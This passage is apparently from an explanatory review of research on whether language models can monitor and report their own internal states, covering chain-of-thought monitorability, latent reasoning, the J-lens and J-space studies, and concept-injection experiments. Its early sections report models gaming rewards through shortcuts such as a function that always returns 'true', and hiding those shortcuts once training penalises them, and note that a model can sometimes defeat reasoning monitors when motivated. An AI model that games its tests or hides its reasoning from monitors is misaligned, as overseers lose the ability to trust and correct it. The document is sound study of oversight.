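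Some experimental models replace written reasoning steps with vectors that they feed back into the network, which researchers call latent reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) adapts the hint experiment to these models to compare how well an observer can detect reliance on a hint in written and latent reasoning. An observer can't simply read a latent trace to see whether the model mentioned the hint.

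OpenAI also studied how well models can control the contents of their chain of thought, and found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. OpenAI treats this control and the ability to reason silently as imperfect proxies for monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify what a model is doing, such as whether it will cause harm. For example, a model that can reason silently may still write everything down. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that covered the study, adds that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in separate tests. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute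 had anticipated.

### What happens when training penalises the text

Penalising a model for bad reasoning can remove that reasoning from what it writes without stopping the behaviour. *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* (The Decoder, 2025) describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which GPT-4o read a more advanced model's reasoning during training and looked for reward hacking, which means earning the reward through an unintended shortcut. The advanced model often stated its shortcuts openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In one case, the tests checked only whether a function finished, so the model wrote a function that only returned "true". Once training penalised such thoughts, the model stopped writing them but kept taking the shortcuts.

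Google has since measured the effect of such pressure. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words, fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

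Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the reasoning was hidden from the process that assigned rewards, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the decline in mentions, although the evidence comes from a single small run. At the end of the original run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts.

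Pressure of this kind doesn't always have a clear effect. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some of its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. After investigating, it judged that substantial damage was unlikely. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts this, and its author wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused him. The effect probably depends a good deal on how strongly the text influences the reward.

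Training can also make written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats the chain of thought as a representation that a model learns in order to produce its output, and which may not suit an observer's purposes. The study added a stage of training without labels for bad behaviour or feedback from a monitor, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade. This restored much of the lost monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative, including some trained under direct pressure from a monitor. In models that had not lost monitorability, it helped monitors predict safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. The result does not establish that the reasoning became faithful, because a more informative text can still omit causes.

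### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, because copying an answer takes almost no computation. But if a long calculation needs more successive steps than the model's layers can perform, some intermediate results have to pass through the text. Many safety researchers therefore argue that written reasoning remains informative on tasks that a model can't do without it, even if it is unreliable on easy ones.

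Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They repeated earlier hint experiments but made the hints harder to use, so that a model needed several steps to extract an answer. The models then wrote those steps down, where a monitor could see them. Models could learn to obscure what they were doing, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*.

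In broader tests, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, although it uses more computation. These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that the longer texts were the ones that omitted the hint. Chen and colleagues looked for an explicit acknowledgement of one planted cause, while a monitor can use any clue in the text, so a chain of thought that omits the hint can still reveal a lot.

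A current model also provides some evidence for the argument. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that it then performs worse on hard tasks.

Whether written reasoning reveals what an observer wants to detect depends on whether the model needs to write in order to do it. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning was less faithful on their harder set of questions, by 44% for Claude and 32% for DeepSeek-R1 in relative terms. This doesn't contradict the argument, because a hint takes no more work to follow when the question is hard, and it is more useful to a model that can't solve the question.

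So the evidence supports the argument, but for a shrinking range of tasks. As pre-training improves and architectures allow more computation per token, models can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, and results from 2025 may already overstate what a current model has to write down. The argument also covers only the intermediate results that a model can't do without. The model can still leave out why it chose one method over another, or that it guessed a value. For example, it might have to write out a long multiplication to get the right product, but it can do so without mentioning that it doubted one of the digits.

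## What of its own computation could a model read?

While a model writes out a long multiplication, its activations may hold two candidates for a digit even though the text shows only one. The model can use this information only if a later step of its computation can access those activations. The architecture limits that access in ways that training cannot change.

### Routes through the network

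When layer 40 of a 50-layer network writes a result to the residual stream, layers 41 to 50 receive it in full at the same token position, unless a layer in between cancels part of it.

Attention carries information to later positions. At each layer, the attention module turns the stream into keys, which help determine how strongly later positions attend to this one, and values, which hold the content they receive. The software stores both, but attention at layer 20 reads only layer 20's keys and values. The information layer 40 adds to the stream first appears in the keys and values of layer 41, so only layers 41 to 50 can retrieve it at later positions. No attention module can retrieve what layer 50 adds. Without written tokens, the model is therefore limited to 50 successive steps, even if it spreads the work over thousands of positions.

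*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, calls depth and token position a transformer's two time dimensions. It notes that attention can recover states from earlier tokens without the decay that limits people's working memory, but only if an earlier layer computed those states.

A model computes the probabilities of possible next tokens after its last layer, so no layer receives them. The software then draws one token and returns only that token to layer 1, which reveals almost nothing about how close the choice was. If the token is "prime", layer 1 receives the same input whether its probability was 51% or 99%. If a model correctly reports that two answers were nearly tied, it must have read an earlier state that led to the tie or made a new estimate of its uncertainty from the text.

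None of these routes gives access to the weights. A layer multiplies the stream by its matrices, but no operation copies those matrices into the stream, where later layers could read them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its partial results were activations, so later layers could in principle have read them. The method that produced them was in the weights, and the activations did not have to include a description of it. This gives us reason to expect models to be better at reporting what they currently represent than how they arrived at it. An AI agent with access to its own weight file could open it, but it would be studying billions of numbers from the outside, as an engineer would.

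### How much each route can carry

Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most log₂(128,256) bits, or about 17. Its residual stream has 8,192 numbers. If each takes up 16 bits, one state of the stream occupies 131,072 bits, roughly 7,700 times as many as a token conveys. Attention reads a compressed version of the stream, because the model stores only 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values at each of its 80 layers.

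| What the model passes on from one position | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A written token | one choice out of 128,256 | at most 17 |
| Keys and values at one layer | 2,048 numbers | 32,768 |
| Residual stream at one layer | 8,192 numbers | 131,072 |
| Keys and values at all layers | 163,840 numbers | 2,621,440 |

The storage figures greatly overstate how much information a later layer can use. A difference between two states is usable only if later layers respond to it, and changing the last binary digit of one of 8,192 numbers will rarely change their response. Networks also represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. A layer that reads one concept therefore picks up some interference from the others.

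Apart from rounding, the weights and the text so far determine a model's internal state, so strictly speaking the state contains no information beyond them. It is useful, as in Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, because the network has already done the computation needed to produce it.

The comparison also understates what text can do. A hundred tokens can carry up to 1,700 bits, and every layer can use them.

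### Feeding vectors back into the network

Latent reasoning models can pass more information back to layer 1 than models that return only a chosen token. The best-known example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). In its latent mode, the model uses the final vector at one position as the input at the next instead of choosing a token, so layer 1 receives the whole vector. The researchers started from written reasoning and replaced its steps with vectors a few at a time during training.

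Researchers tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On a logic task that involves searching through linked statements, Coconut scored 97.0%, against 77.5% for ordinary written reasoning. On the math benchmark GSM8K, it scored 34.1%, against 42.9% for written reasoning. Coconut's vectors seemed to help with search because one vector could represent several possible next steps, while a written step can state only one. CODI, a 2025 successor, trained the model to match the internal state that written reasoning produces just before the answer. It roughly equalled written reasoning on GSM8K at the same model size.

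When a model feeds a vector back into itself instead of a written token, it can keep several candidates at once. This would be useful for self-monitoring, since a token records only the chosen candidate. But the vector can carry a wrong intermediate result as easily as a right one, and nothing marks it as something to assess. The model will learn to check its vectors only if checking improves whatever the training rewards. It also cannot reread those steps as text, which is the one form of self-checking that already works to some extent.

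### What internal monitoring would need

A model can detect that it guessed a digit rather than worked it out only if its activations differ between the two cases. If they don't, an outside observer can't tell from the activations either. The difference must also appear early enough for later layers to use it. If it first appears at layer 48 of 50, only the last two layers can read it, both at that token position and at all later ones.

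A probe may find such a signal even though no later layer responds to it. The model learns to use the signal only if training rewards doing so. Pre-training rewards it little, because other people wrote the text and the model's guesses don't affect what they wrote next. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems rewards it more, since rechecking a guessed digit can turn a failed solution into a successful one.

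To report the signal, the model also needs words tied to it. It can already use the word "guess", but it learned when to use it from human writing. Tying the word to an internal state requires an independent way to establish when the state was present. Wrong answers are easy to identify when the correct ones are known. A claim such as "I considered a 7 here" is harder to check, because a researcher would have to measure the state or plant it. Some researchers now train models on states they have measured or planted.

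Lastly, the signal has to influence later reasoning, for example by leading the model to redo the multiplication. A truthful report doesn't improve the answer if it comes afterward.

A model could meet some of these requirements and fail others. Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the internal states that a model can put into words, then tested what else those states do.

### The Jacobian lens

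A small change to the residual stream at one layer spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and later ones. The method uses the Jacobian, a table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream per unit of change in one number of the stream at the earlier layer.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix a concept's general effects with its role in that prompt. In a question about legs, for instance, a nudge towards "spider" might mostly raise the probability of "eight". Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the Jacobians over a thousand varied prompts. Effects peculiar to one context tend to cancel out, and what remains is the tendency to say "spider" itself, now or later. For each layer ℓ,

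J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h is the residual stream, t is the position of the nudge, and t′ is the same or a later position. To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output steps:

lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J(ℓ) × h)).

Here U is the output matrix, norm is the rescaling step before it, and softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the state disposes the model to say. Leaving out J(ℓ) gives the logit lens. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, includes J(ℓ) to correct for differences in format between layers.

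*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers it examined, and nothing about spiders or legs until after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24.

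An older method called the tuned lens also fits a matrix to each layer, but by regression on the model's eventual output, and it tends to show the final answer rather than the intermediate steps. Neel Nanda explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). Regression picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, including conclusions the network hasn't computed yet. A tiny nudge is too small to trigger that further processing, so it more closely measures what is in the stream at that moment. Nanda leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic invited him to write the review.

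The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. In roughly the first third of the network its output is mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether those layers lack reportable content or the lens fails to find it. Natural language autoencoders, which train a separate model to describe activations in sentences, can express more complex ideas, but they may also describe ideas that the activations don't contain. Nanda adds that tools based on words could stop working on models trained extensively to reason in vectors, because those models' internal representations may become less like language.

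### What the J-space is

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that one can build by adding up a small number of these J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight. They don't use the subspace spanned by all the vectors because there are more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors together can span the whole stream.

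A simple case shows why the J-space isn't a linear subspace. If a plane has three J-lens vectors and only one may be used at a time, the J-space is three rays that start at the same point. The three vectors span the plane, but adding a point on one ray to a point on another usually gives a point on none of them.

The researchers found the limit of 25 by rebuilding each activation from more and more J-lens vectors until another vector helped no more than a random direction would, which typically happened at about 25 vectors in the middle layers. Picking 25 words from a vocabulary the size of Llama's takes about 340 bits, far more than the 17 bits of a token and far less than the 131,072 bits of storage. The 340-bit figure is only a rough illustration, since it ignores how active each vector is and treats related words as independent.

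The J-space holds fewer separate ideas than words. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read appeared in the J-lens at any one point, and only one or two at any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole 80-word list appeared once Claude had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The J-space seems to have represented the category "animal" through its members.

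These vectors account for a small part of the variation in the network's activations. The researchers recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. *J-Space* warns against reading such figures as a share of the network's dimensions or information.

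Yet the J-space part, though small, had most of the influence on what the model reported. In one test, Claude silently chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. The researchers replaced its choice with another and counted how often the replacement reached the model's five most probable answers. It did so in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space parts, and in 5% when they swapped the remainders, scaled to the same size. The 5% fell to zero when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

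### Replacing a spider with an ant

Directions chosen for their effect on words would be expected to affect what a model names, so that result is not very surprising. Whether the model also reasons with them is more informative. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered 8. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

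They then exchanged "spider" and "ant". If V is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for these words, the pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each in the residual stream h, as a pair of numbers c = V⁺h. The new state is

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c).

For example, if c were 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the operation would subtract 4 units of the spider vector, add 4 units of the ant vector, and leave everything outside these two directions unchanged. After this operation, Claude answered 6.

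Swaps of this kind produced the expected new answer on 54% of prompts with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, in a set of 50 prompts that each required one unstated intermediate step. The same swap also worked for different questions. When the researchers replaced France with China, Claude answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. However, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded in trials with countries, months, animals and number words, rising to 101 when the swaps were twice as strong. Most of the failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap.

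The researchers also swapped the answers themselves at different depths, to test whether the spider vector simply contains some of the vector for "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

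Nanda found this convincing for Claude. But when he and two colleagues repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects their questions were too easy, because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which the network may relate by simple addition. They reproduced the multilingual results and, more weakly, some others, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. He thinks mistakes they made or the weaker model may explain the failures. The evidence that models have reportable intermediate steps is therefore stronger than the evidence for the details, which comes mostly from one family of models.

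### Silent arithmetic

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model copied the sentence correctly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it showed "edly", the fragment the model was about to write.

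When the model was told to think about citrus fruits, "orange" and "lemon" appeared, along with words such as "thinking" and "imagery" that describe the activity. Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. Concepts the model was told to ignore appeared less often than those it was told to think about, but more often than those that weren't mentioned.

This looks like the control over internal states that Aoki and colleagues largely failed to find with their feedback scores. But their models had to work out from a score which internal property to change, while Claude received the target in words. A model may well be able to bring a named concept into its J-space without being able to adjust an arbitrary pattern of activations.

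The number of layers limits how well a model can check a longer calculation at a single position. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps. Across successive layers, the J-lens ranked 21 highest, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers, which left little of the network to check the answer at that position.

### What survives when the J-space is suppressed

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was likely to say next, to disrupt its reasoning and not just its choice of words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. Even under the heaviest suppression, it answered multiple-choice questions, classified sentiment, judged grammar and extracted answers from passages about as well as before.

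Claude's accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Its performance on summaries, analogies, translation, sonnets and trivia questions without answer options fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its results on GSM8K held up much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the text could hold the intermediate results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is too strong given the GSM8K result.

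Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic and the others as flexible. The distinction is partly circular, since they also suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space. It can also be unintuitive, since translation suffers even though a language model has presumably been trained on a lot of it.

Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. Claude said "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

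The other experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue such text, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line to know where to break it. While Claude did this, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect on where it broke the line. When Claude was asked how long the line was, the numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

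### Whether this amounts to a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that they can all read from. The theory is meant to explain conscious access, but one can assess the functional comparison without deciding whether a model has experiences.

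In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, distinguish global availability, which lets a system use a piece of information flexibly, from self-monitoring, in which a system obtains information about itself and reasons with it. Dehaene and Naccache consider global availability established in Claude but see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring.

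They use "self-monitoring" to mean that a system examines its own states, estimates whether they will lead to its goal, detects its errors, and represents what it does and doesn't know. They recommended testing whether the J-space encodes confidence and error detection. The closest result so far comes from an experiment in which Claude had to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept. The concept usually appeared in the J-lens anyway. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% before post-training. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the instruction itself may have prompted these words, without the model detecting an actual failure.

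Dehaene and Naccache also describe features of the brain's workspace that Claude lacks or may lack. Brain activity circulates in loops that can sustain a thought, while information in a transformer moves only from lower to higher layers within a pass. The layers and the written tokens may partly make up for the missing loops. Information also tends to enter the brain's workspace suddenly and completely, which Dehaene and Naccache call ignition. After they raised this point, the Anthropic team gave Claude inputs that blended the names of two countries. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way up, the network mostly settled on one country or the other.

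If the network resolved competing answers in the same way, its upper layers might keep little trace that two answers were nearly tied, and a model would have trouble reporting it. But the experiment concerned ambiguous inputs, and other J-lens readings do show competing answers together. When Claude silently counted a line of 40 characters, "forty" appeared along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty".

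Other commentators accept the findings but question the name "global workspace". In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors find strong evidence for a privileged set of representations that a model can report and reason with, but they are not yet convinced that these form a single system with shared rules for what gets in. The J-lens selects directions for their influence on later words, and directions might have that influence for many unrelated reasons. An experiment on attention provides some evidence of a shared mechanism. Disabling the 1% of attention components in the relevant layers that best relay J-space content cut the rate at which Claude reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling random ones did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues consider this inconclusive, because each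 of these components might relay only fragments of the J-space.

*Anthropic's global workvibes theory* relays objections from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. He notes that the researchers themselves say the older logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and that open models show no clear division into input, workspace and output layers. Nanda's results for Qwen are somewhere in between, with several overlapping bands of layers that are less distinct than Claude's. Nanda is confident that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but takes no firm position on the comparison with the brain. izaktait, in *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, also prefers "working memory", because the layers do the processing and the J-space only keeps their results available. Whatever it is called, a store of intermediate results gives a monitor something to read, but some other process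 has to do the monitoring.

### Which states a model could report

On this evidence, a model can most easily report a concept that has a short name, is active in the middle layers, and is relevant to the task or question. The researchers found no comparable access to the rest of the activations, but a method that looks only for words would miss any reportable state in another format.

The Spanish passage shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still misdescribe what drives behaviour. After the swap, Claude's statement that the passage was French depended on its J-space, but the process that continued the passage used another representation of the language, which still encoded Spanish. Without an intervention, the two representations would normally agree and the report would be correct, but when they differ, the model reports the one in its J-space.

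In the line-length experiment, the count entered the J-space only when the question called for it, so a question may cause a model to work out what it then reports. If a user asks whether the model was sure of an earlier digit, the model may retrieve a trace of its earlier uncertainty, or it may evaluate the digit again. Both could produce the same answer, but only the first would report the earlier state.

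A state can also be present in the J-space without affecting what the model does. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then began its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens, yet Claude still argued for the option in 88% of cases and almost never objected. When they began its reply with a factual error, other words of conflict appeared, and Claude nearly always corrected itself or stopped. Both cases met the monitoring requirement of a signal in readable form, but the model had a use for that signal only when the reply began with a factual error.

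Most of what the J-lens reveals is about the subject matter, such as spiders or sums, rather than the model's own processing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that explicit representations of the model's own thinking are the exception. To meet Singh and colleagues' second-order requirement, J-space content would have to represent other internal states. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether it does, or whether it is just ordinary content in a more accessible form.

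Nanda and his colleagues found a possible exception in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These appeared in the J-lens when the model read ambiguous sentences, including crossword clues and gibberish. Qwen normally recognised the pun in the prompt "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." When the researchers subtracted the vectors for these phrases, it tended to miss such jokes, and in one example it explained the nutritional benefits of eggs. The phrases may help resolve the ambiguity, though the results are preliminary and the subtraction may simply have impaired the model. It is also unclear whether they represent the sentence's ambiguity or the fact that Qwen hasn't yet understood it, and only the second would be a judgement about its own processing.

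## Can a model notice a state planted in its activations?

Researchers can check a model's self-report by measuring its internal state, but the tools for reading activations can give wrong readings. Planting a known state avoids this problem because the researcher knows the right answer in advance. The researcher adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream and asks the model whether it notices anything. Running the same prompt without the vector shows whether the report depends on it. Lindsey calls this method concept injection, and most later experiments copy or modify his version.

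### How concept injection works

A concept vector is a kind of steering vector. To make one for a word, Lindsey gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average for 100 other words. He made vectors for 50 words, including "dust", "trumpets" and "secrecy". To inject a vector, he multiplied it by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it at the layer it came from. He tested layers spaced evenly through each model.

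The test is a short conversation. The user explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on half of the trials. After a fixed reply of "Ok", the user asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the model's answer. Control trials use the same conversation without the injection.

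Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim a detection, and name the concept or something closely related. The claim had to come before the first mention of the concept or at the same time. This rule applies Lindsey's internality criterion by excluding answers in which the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. One answer failed this rule because Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injected thought, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that the word was odd.

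### Results with Claude

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. For Opus 4.1, this was a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and an injection strength of 2 or 4. None of the production Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials. Lindsey ran only 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so picking the best combination probably exaggerates the success rate somewhat. But a model that never raises a false alarm and must also name the concept would almost never succeed by guessing.

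At low strengths, Opus 4.1 usually denied that anything was there. It also missed some concepts at strengths where it detected others. Sometimes the denial showed the vector's influence. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer. After an injection of "dust", Opus 4.1 described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and after "vegetables" it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger injections produced garbled text.

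Lindsey checked whether the vectors just made Claude more likely to say yes. He injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and Claude did not say yes more often. He also considered that a vector might make Claude inclined to mention its concept, and that claiming to detect it might be the easiest way to do so. He therefore told Claude to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the concept without claiming a detection. Claude still succeeded in 18% of trials.

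The ability depends heavily on how the model is asked. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. The ability also depends on training. Models that had only been pre-trained often claimed to detect thoughts on control trials, and none of them did better on injection trials than would be expected from their rate of false alarms.

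### Separating a thought from the text

Concept vectors come from a model's activations on text, so injecting one might just make the model misread its prompt. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while Claude read an unrelated sentence. When he asked which word it was thinking about, Claude often gave one related to the injected concept, and when he asked it to repeat the sentence, it could do so exactly. Every model he tested did both tasks well above chance. He doesn't find this very surprising, since a network can keep the words of a sentence and more abstract concepts in different layers. However, the Opus models did much worse when he removed the instruction "Answer immediately".

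Another experiment comes closer to self-evaluation, because Claude had to judge its own output. Lindsey asked Claude what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply, "bread", himself as if Claude had said it. When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he injected the "bread" vector while Claude was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting a vector for some other word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, didn't have this effect.

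Claude therefore seems to compare the reply with what it had represented beforehand, not just judge whether the word suits the sentence. This comparison could help a model notice when what it wrote differs from what it worked out. It wouldn't catch an error in the reasoning itself, since a reply that matches a mistaken intention would pass. The injection worked best slightly over halfway up the network and had no effect at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

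Lindsey also tested whether Claude could hold a concept in mind on request. For instance, he told it to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely its activations matched the "aquariums" vector. They matched more closely than when he told it not to think about aquariums. Even when told not to, though, its activations usually matched that vector more closely than the vectors for unrelated concepts. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the concept faded by the last layer, while in the older Claude 3 models it was still present there and could influence the next word. These results agree with what Gurnee and colleagues later saw through the J-lens. Lindsey points out, however, that a model may be able to control a state without being aware of it.

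### Detecting an injection without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the main experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts instead of 50. When incoherent answers are excluded, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of trials at the best layer, and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models were much worse at naming the concept. At the best layers for naming, Qwen was right in 13.9% of trials and Llama in 12.9%, even with a lenient grader that accepted loosely related words.

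The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Of the 4,733 answers in which Qwen named a wrong concept, 74.8% named "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models could partly identify the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "river".

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. The models may produce the right word only because the injected vector is still making it more likely. To test this, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept far less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. The timing of the guesses also fits their account. Wrong guesses appeared around the twelfth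 word of an answer, while correct ones appeared on average between the fifteenth and the forty-third, depending on the layer.

Other controls suggest that the 53.9% figure overstates detection. During an injection, Qwen rarely said yes to plain factual questions, but it agreed more often with odd claims presented in the same format as the main test. At the layer with the highest detection rate and at the greatest injection strength, it said in 29% of trials that it could feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model, whose conversation it had only read, as in itself.

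At some layers, Qwen reported more injections in itself than in the other model. Lederman and Mahowald at first took this gap as evidence that Qwen has direct access to its states. They lost confidence in this when a longer prompt about Qwen itself lowered the rate of reported injections about as much as the prompt about another model had. They still think Qwen detects injections at these layers, because its detection rate there stayed above the rate in every control.

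Models that process images as well as text also detect injected concepts more often than they name them correctly. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection in 61% of trials with an injected concept, 9% of trials with a random vector, and no trials without an injection. It named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials, whereas the same injection led it to produce the word 8.7% of the time when the prompt didn't ask about its thoughts. Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts, and raised only three false alarms in 972 control trials.

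### Asking after the injection has stopped

In Lindsey's main test, the vector still acts on the model while it answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector before the model answered. They injected a concept into the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an opening exchange, then switched the injection off and asked the model about it. The text of the exchange was fixed, so it held no clue. The information could reach the answer only through the keys and values the model had stored for the earlier tokens.

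With a plain question, an injection raised the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document that explained how a transformer can retrieve earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The document therefore hadn't simply made the model more likely to answer "yes" whether or not there was an injection.

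The injection barely affected clear factual questions, but it had a larger effect on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. It raised "yes" on those questions by up to 25.8 points, and in some conditions by more than on the question about injections. Part of the effect on the injection question may therefore be a general shift in answers the model is unsure of.

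The effect of the document was also hard to predict. When the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed especially salient, meaningless filler text worked better than the informative document. The document lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly stated that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, which suggests that it could not identify the kind of change they had made.

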